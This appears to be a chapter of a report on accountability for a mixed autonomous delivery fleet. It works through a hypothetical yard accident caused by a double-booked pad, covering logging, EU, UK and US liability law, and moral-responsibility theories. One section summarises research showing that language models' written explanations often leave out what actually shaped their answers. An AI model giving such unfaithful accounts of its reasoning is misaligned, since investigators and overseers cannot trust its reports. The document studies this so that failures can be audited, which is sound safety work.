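UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators (SPIs), measurements that show whether the safety case still holds once the system is in use. For rerouting, the operator could track the share of routes that supervisors reverse, and restore sign-off if it rises above one in 500. Counting only collisions would be too narrow, because a company that did so would have recorded zero while Waymo was receiving its 12 citations. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues,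 2024) proposes "meta-SPIs", which monitor how well the indicators themselves perform. For example, a fleet could count the harmful orders that drivers, residents or schools report before any of its own indicators changes.

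## Recording decisions and assigning responsibility

A fleet that has passed all its tests may still injure someone. The injured person, the insurer and perhaps the police will then want to know what happened and who is responsible. This section works through a hypothetical accident in the example fleet in March 2027.

### The accident

A hospital has a pad in its service yard where drones land and vans hand over boxes. The two depots' servers each keep a copy of the pad's booking list and normally update each other every few seconds. But the pad has no single owner, so losing the link between the servers can cause a double booking like the one described earlier.

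| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:31:00 | The link between the depots fails |
| 14:31:30 | An alert about the link goes to an IT inbox at head office, where nobody reads it until 15:10 |
| 14:34:20 | The north depot's server books the pad for a drone from 14:44 |
| 14:34:35 | The south depot's server books it for a van from 14:45 |
| 14:34:50 | A supervisor gets three minutes' notice of the drone's launch |
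| 14:35:40 | She opens the notice, sees that the pad is free and lets the launch go ahead |
| 14:44:10 | The drone lands |
| 14:45:20 | A hospital porter kneels beside it to release the box |
| 14:45:40 | The van turns into the yard and knocks him over, breaking his wrist |

The van was driving at 10 kilometres an hour, the limit the operator had set for the yard. A waste container hid the porter until the van was two metres away. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the van needed 2.16 metres to stop, so it hit him at a little under 5 kilometres an hour. At 9 kilometres an hour, it would have stopped 12 centimetres short of him.

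### What the records must contain

The south server timestamped the van's booking 14:34:10, ten seconds before the drone's. But its clock was 25 seconds slow, so the van's booking actually came 15 seconds after the drone's. An investigator who didn't know this would conclude that the north depot had taken a pad that was already booked. Each server should regularly record how far its clock is from a shared reference.

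The rest of the reconstruction depends on the following records.

| Record | What it shows in this accident |
|---|---|
| Inputs and their age | The south server's booking list was 3 minutes 35 seconds old |
| Versions of the model, software, map and authority table | Both servers had the same versions, so a mismatch wasn't the cause |
| The order | The van was to stop on the pad at 14:45 |
| Checks | The route, the charge and the age of the data all passed; the limit for the data was five minutes |
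| Authority rule | The agent used the row for assigning a parcel to an idle van, "act and record" |
| Notifications | One supervisor knew about the drone; none knew about the van or the failed link |
| What the supervisor's screen showed | The north depot's list, with no other booking for the pad |
| The van's own data | Its speed, when it detected the porter and when it braked |

These records show two mistakes that nobody could have found by examining the van alone. A five-minute age limit was far too long for a list that normally changes every few seconds. The authority table also had no row for booking a shared pad, so the agent applied the rule for parcels.

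Different organisations hold the evidence. The van's maker may have the braking data, and the hospital's camera may overwrite its recording after a week. The operator needs contracts that give it quick access, and someone has to ask for the recording before then. The servers should send copies of their logs to a computer that the agent can't change, since an intruder or a failed disk could otherwise destroy the evidence.

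Text records take up little space. If each of 5,000 orders a day needs 20 kilobytes, ten years of records take up about 365 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. Video needs far more. Forty vans with four cameras each, at 5 megabits per second per camera, would produce 8.6 terabytes a day if they recorded day and night. The footage would also show many people who had nothing to do with any accident. The operator could keep only the minutes around a collision, a hard stop or a complaint, but it would then lose footage of any accident that nobody reported in time.

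### Why the agent's explanation isn't proof

The south server's log also contains a note from the language model: "Pad free at 14:45. Nearest van with enough charge." The stated reason doesn't establish why the model chose the pad. A language model generates an explanation in the same way as any other text, so the explanation may not match the calculation that led to the order.

Experiments have found that a language model's explanation of its answer can leave out what influenced that answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to questions and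 looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Newer models may do better, and neither experiment involved a fleet, but an investigator can't assume that a model's stated reason is complete.

Rerunning the decision with one input changed is more reliable than relying on the model's note. Suppose an investigator runs the same model on the saved inputs 100 times, and it books the pad 96 times. She then adds a line stating that the list is more than three minutes old, and over another 100 runs it books the pad 95 times. The age of the list evidently made little difference, whatever the model wrote in its note. If she removes the nearest van and the model picks the next nearest, distance probably did matter.

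These reruns need the exact model, settings and inputs, including the instructions and tool replies. If the operator rents the model, the supplier may have withdrawn that version by the time a court asks about it, so the contract should state how long the supplier will keep it available. The model's note is still worth keeping because an investigator can use it to decide what to test, and it may be what a supervisor read before approving an order.

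### What each party controlled

The van's maker controlled how the van responded to what its sensors detected. It could have made the van slow down wherever something blocked its view, which would have prevented the injury. The maker could not have known that the pad was double-booked.

The drone's maker had less to do with the accident. The drone landed where it was told to and switched off its motors. It could have broadcast its position while on the ground, but that would have helped only if the van could receive the signal.

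The orchestrator's supplier controlled the cause of the conflict. It let both servers book the pad while they were out of contact, and it set the default age limit to five minutes. Giving the pad a single owner would have prevented the double booking.

The developer trained the model and could have warned customers that it gives little weight to the age of data. But the supplier decided what data the model would receive and whether a separate program would check the result. A fixed-rule program using the same list would also have booked the pad, because the list showed it as free.

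The fleet operator wrote the authority table, chose the yard's speed limit and decided who would receive alerts. It could have found the fault before going live by disconnecting the link between the depots and requesting the same pad from both. Mondaq's *How Will The Transport Manager's Role Change When Fleets Become Automated?* describes a similar case, in which a driverless lorry leaves a depot with mud on a sensor and later fails to detect another vehicle properly. Investigators would examine the driving system, but would probably also ask why anyone had let the lorry out in that condition.

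The hospital owned the pad and had moved the waste container to the corner two days earlier. It could have put up a barrier to keep vans out while a porter was on the pad.

The supervisor could have prevented the accident only by cancelling the launch. She had 2 minutes and 10 seconds to do so, but her screen showed a free pad and she had no reason to doubt it.

On these facts, the supplier and the operator bear most of the responsibility. Either could easily have removed the conflict before the accident, without having to predict what the model would do that afternoon.

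### Who answers in law

Some legal rules on responsibility provide for compensating the injured person, while others only require a company to report a crash or correct a vehicle's driving.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Who answers | Does it cover the orchestrator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products supplied from 9 December 2026; many countries haven't yet passed their own laws | Makers of products and components, and some sellers | Yes, as software |
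| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Main safety scheme not yet in force | The entity responsible for self-driving, and a licensed operator | Only indirectly |
| California's notices of noncompliance | In force since 1 July 2026 | The manufacturer of the driving technology | No |
| US federal crash-reporting order | Third amended version took effect in June 2025 | Companies named in the order | Not separately |

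#### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, even if they weren't careless. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May 2026 from 9 December.

Each member state has to pass its own law to apply the Directive. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed theirs by September 2026, and twelve other countries had drafts, according to Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026). Germany published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). In a country that misses the deadline, the porter generally couldn't rely on the Directive itself against a private company.

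If the operator bought its vans in 2025 and the supplier delivered the orchestrator in January 2027, the new rules would cover the orchestrator but not the vans. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update can bring an older product under the new rules, so a major software release for the vans might mean the rules cover them too.

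The Directive counts software as a product, and its introduction treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers, as DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) points out. The porter could therefore claim from the orchestrator's supplier, arguing that people are entitled to expect booking software not to send a van onto an occupied pad. In deciding whether the orchestrator was defective, the court would also have to consider how it could foreseeably interact with other products, such as the van and the drone.

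The van's maker could also be liable for the orchestrator's defect if it had authorised the connection between the two and the defect made the van unsafe. A claim against the model developer would be harder, because the porter would have to show that a defect in the model had made the orchestrator defective. The Directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The supplier might still be liable if it had built such a model into its product, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

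An operator that develops its own orchestrator is its manufacturer, even if it never sells a copy, but one that only uses the orchestrator is not. An operator is also liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies someone else's product without the manufacturer's involvement and then puts it into service. The Directive leaves other claims in place, so the porter could still sue the operator for negligence or claim from the hospital under national law.

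The porter would have to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. Once he showed that his claim was plausible, the court could order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, and if the supplier refused, the court would presume that the orchestrator was defective. Under the German law, a court can also order third parties to disclose evidence, so the operator might have to hand over its logs even if the porter sued only the supplier. However, A&O Shearman notes that a third party's refusal doesn't lead to the same presumption.

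The duty covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The text doesn't make clear what happens if the supplier never recorded the age of the booking list. The porter might then rely on another presumption, available to claimants who face "excessive difficulties" because of technical complexity, but he would still have to show that a defect was likely. Finland and Sweden have omitted "excessive" from their proposals, which arguably makes the presumption easier to use, but Lanphear and colleagues question whether the Directive allows the omission.

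The supplier couldn't reduce what it owed the porter by blaming the operator's speed limit or the hospital's container. If both the supplier and the van's maker were liable, he could claim the full amount from either, and the one that paid could then try to recover a share from the other. A contract between the companies can't limit the porter's rights, but it can affect who pays in the end, because a manufacturer may have agreed not to recover the cost from a small company whose software it used.

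A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that a defect arose after the product left its hands. That defence doesn't apply to defects caused by software updates, or by missing safety updates, that were within the manufacturer's control. If the supplier had introduced the five-minute limit in an update, it would still be liable.

Only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation under the Directive, and it excludes property used only for professional purposes. The operator therefore couldn't use it to claim for a damaged drone. Claimants have three years from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The overall limit is ten years in most cases, but Legal 500 gives 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear. Accident records should be kept at least until the deadline for any related claim has passed.

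#### The UK Automated Vehicles Act

The main safety provisions of the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) weren't in force when the official text was last checked in June 2026. Only some parts had started, including permits for passenger services, which began on 15 May (Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026)). CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). Parliament still has to approve the safety principles, and techUK expects a further consultation around the turn of the year (*Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*). The accident in March 2027 would therefore happen before the scheme is fully in force.

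If the same accident happened in 2028, two companies could have legal duties. An "authorised self-driving entity" would have general responsibility for ensuring that the van continued to drive safely and legally. If no one was ready to take over during the journey, a licensed operator would be responsible for detecting and dealing with problems. One company might hold both roles.

Neither role clearly includes booking a pad. The Act defines control as control of the vehicle's motion, and an orchestrator decides where the van goes but does not steer it. The Act's definition of a vehicle's "equipment" is broader and might cover a depot server, because it includes electronic equipment outside the vehicle that interacts with equipment inside it. But the safety test concerns how the van travels, so a van could pass it while driving to a pad that someone else has booked.

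The government could fine the self-driving entity if the van did something that would be a driving offence if a person did it. Driving too fast round a blind corner might qualify on a public street, but probably not in a yard closed to the public. The entity is not fined if the only cause was the licensed operator's breach of its own requirements. That exception wouldn't apply here because the van's speed also contributed.

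The Act also creates inspectors who investigate accidents without assigning blame. They can investigate an incident on private land if it involves an authorised vehicle and would have qualified for investigation on a road. They can demand information from anyone, so they could ask the orchestrator's supplier for its booking logs even though the supplier holds neither role.

It isn't yet clear what data companies will have to keep or share. Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, criticise the draft safety principles for not expressly addressing data collection or monitoring. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists insurers' access to vehicle data among the main open issues.

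The UK may follow the EU in treating software and AI systems as products under product liability law. The Law Commission proposed this on 8 October 2026, in a consultation that runs until 14 January 2027. Its final report should follow in late 2027, and the government would then decide whether to legislate. Northern Ireland must implement the EU Directive sooner, by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

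#### California's notices and federal crash reports

Since 1 July 2026, California police officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless vehicle apparently break a traffic law. The notice goes to the manufacturer of the driving technology, which must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it for priority review because the driving looked dangerous. A manufacturer that fails to do so risks its permit, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). Repeated or severe violations can also lead to increasingly strict penalties, up to loss of the permit (KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*).

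An officer could issue a notice if the van's speed broke a traffic law, but double-booking a pad doesn't break one. The orchestrator's supplier would receive the notice only if it also made the driving technology.

At the federal level, NHTSA's Standing General Order requires named companies to report crashes involving automated driving on publicly accessible roads. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, a company must report a crash within five days if the vehicle hit a pedestrian and the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. If the van had hit the porter on the street outside, the operator or the van's maker would probably have had to report it. A closed service yard may fall outside the order, and the orchestrator's supplier would have to report only if NHTSA had named that supplier. NHTSA had amended the order three times by June 2025, so an operator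 should check the current text.

Drones have separate rules. The FAA's Part 107 requires the pilot to report, within ten days, any flight that seriously injures someone. That duty did not apply here because the drone was on the ground with its motors off when the van hit the porter.

The California notice and the federal crash report both start from what the vehicle did. An investigation based on them could result in a van that takes blind corners at 9 kilometres an hour, without fixing the fault that lets two servers book the same pad.

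### Blaming the nearest person

The porter's employer might point out that the porter knelt on a pad where vans stop. The operator might point to the supervisor, whose record reads "notified 14:34:50, opened 14:35:40, did not cancel". Both statements are true but shift attention away from the people who designed the booking system.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone", in a 2019 article of that name, for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over what the system did. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person who takes the blame protects the technology and its makers. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, where much of the public criticism fell on operators and pilots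 dealing with confusing automated systems.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had been looking at her phone, but the NTSB also found that Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its drivers badly and done too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works.

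Elish's argument still allows for the nearest person to be at fault. If the supervisor had seen both bookings and ignored them, she would deserve criticism. An investigator should establish what she knew, what she could have done and how long she had, so the record has to include what was on her screen. Without it, the investigator can tell from the log that she had a chance to cancel, but not whether she had a reason to.

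### Whether anyone can fairly take the blame

Andreas Matthias argues instead, in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), that sometimes nobody deserves the blame. He starts from the idea that people are responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. Neither the maker nor the user of a machine that learns can fully predict its later behaviour. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility don't cover everything these machines do.

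In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow reaches a stricter conclusion about autonomous weapons. If one commits a war crime, he argues, it would be unfair to blame the programmer, who couldn't foresee the decision, or the commander, who didn't make it. The machine can't take the blame either, because nobody can punish something that can't suffer. Sparrow thinks a just war requires that someone be responsible for deaths, so he concludes that armies shouldn't use such weapons.

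The accident at the pad is a poor example of either argument. The model's learning didn't cause the double booking, and an engineer could have predicted the conflict from a diagram of the two servers. Many accidents that people attribute to "the AI" may prove similar once someone reads the records.

Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent has handled a million bookings correctly and then, for no reason anyone can find, sends a van to the wrong side of a barrier. It is usually argued that the supplier could still be at fault for releasing the agent without a monitor, because it knew that language models sometimes make strange errors and chose to let one direct vans near people. The supplier didn't need to foresee that particular mistake, much as the owner of an aggressive dog can be at fault without knowing whom it will bite. But if the supplier had tested thoroughly, added a monitor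 and disclosed the remaining risk, it may have done everything anyone could reasonably ask, and nobody may be to blame.

Strict liability deals with that remaining case by separating payment from blame. Under the Product Liability Directive, the porter doesn't have to show that anyone behaved badly, but he does have to prove a defect or rely on a presumption of one. A court might find that an agent which fails once in a million bookings is as safe as people are entitled to expect, and he would get nothing under the Directive. Strict liability also wouldn't satisfy Sparrow, who wants someone to be responsible for a death, not just to pay for it.

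Compulsory insurance can pay the injured person sooner. Under the UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, so the injured person doesn't have to work out how the software failed. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. But the Act covers only roads and other public places, so it might not cover the hospital's yard. Insurance can also weaken the incentive to prevent accidents. A fleet of 40 vans has so few crashes that its premium may reflect the industry's crash record more than the safety of its own booking system.

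Another approach is to name one company that answers for the whole operation, as the UK scheme does for how a vehicle drives. For a mixed fleet, that would most naturally be the operator. The porter could claim from one company and regulators could question the same one, while the operator could settle with its suppliers how to share the liability. The operator would also have a strong reason to examine an orchestrator closely before buying it.

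However, a small operator could itself become a moral crumple zone. If it can't inspect the booking software, delay an update or get the logs, it would be paying for decisions it had no power to change. Naming the operator as the responsible party is fair only if its contract gives it those powers and a right to recover the cost of the supplier's mistakes. Otherwise, the law should name the supplier as well.
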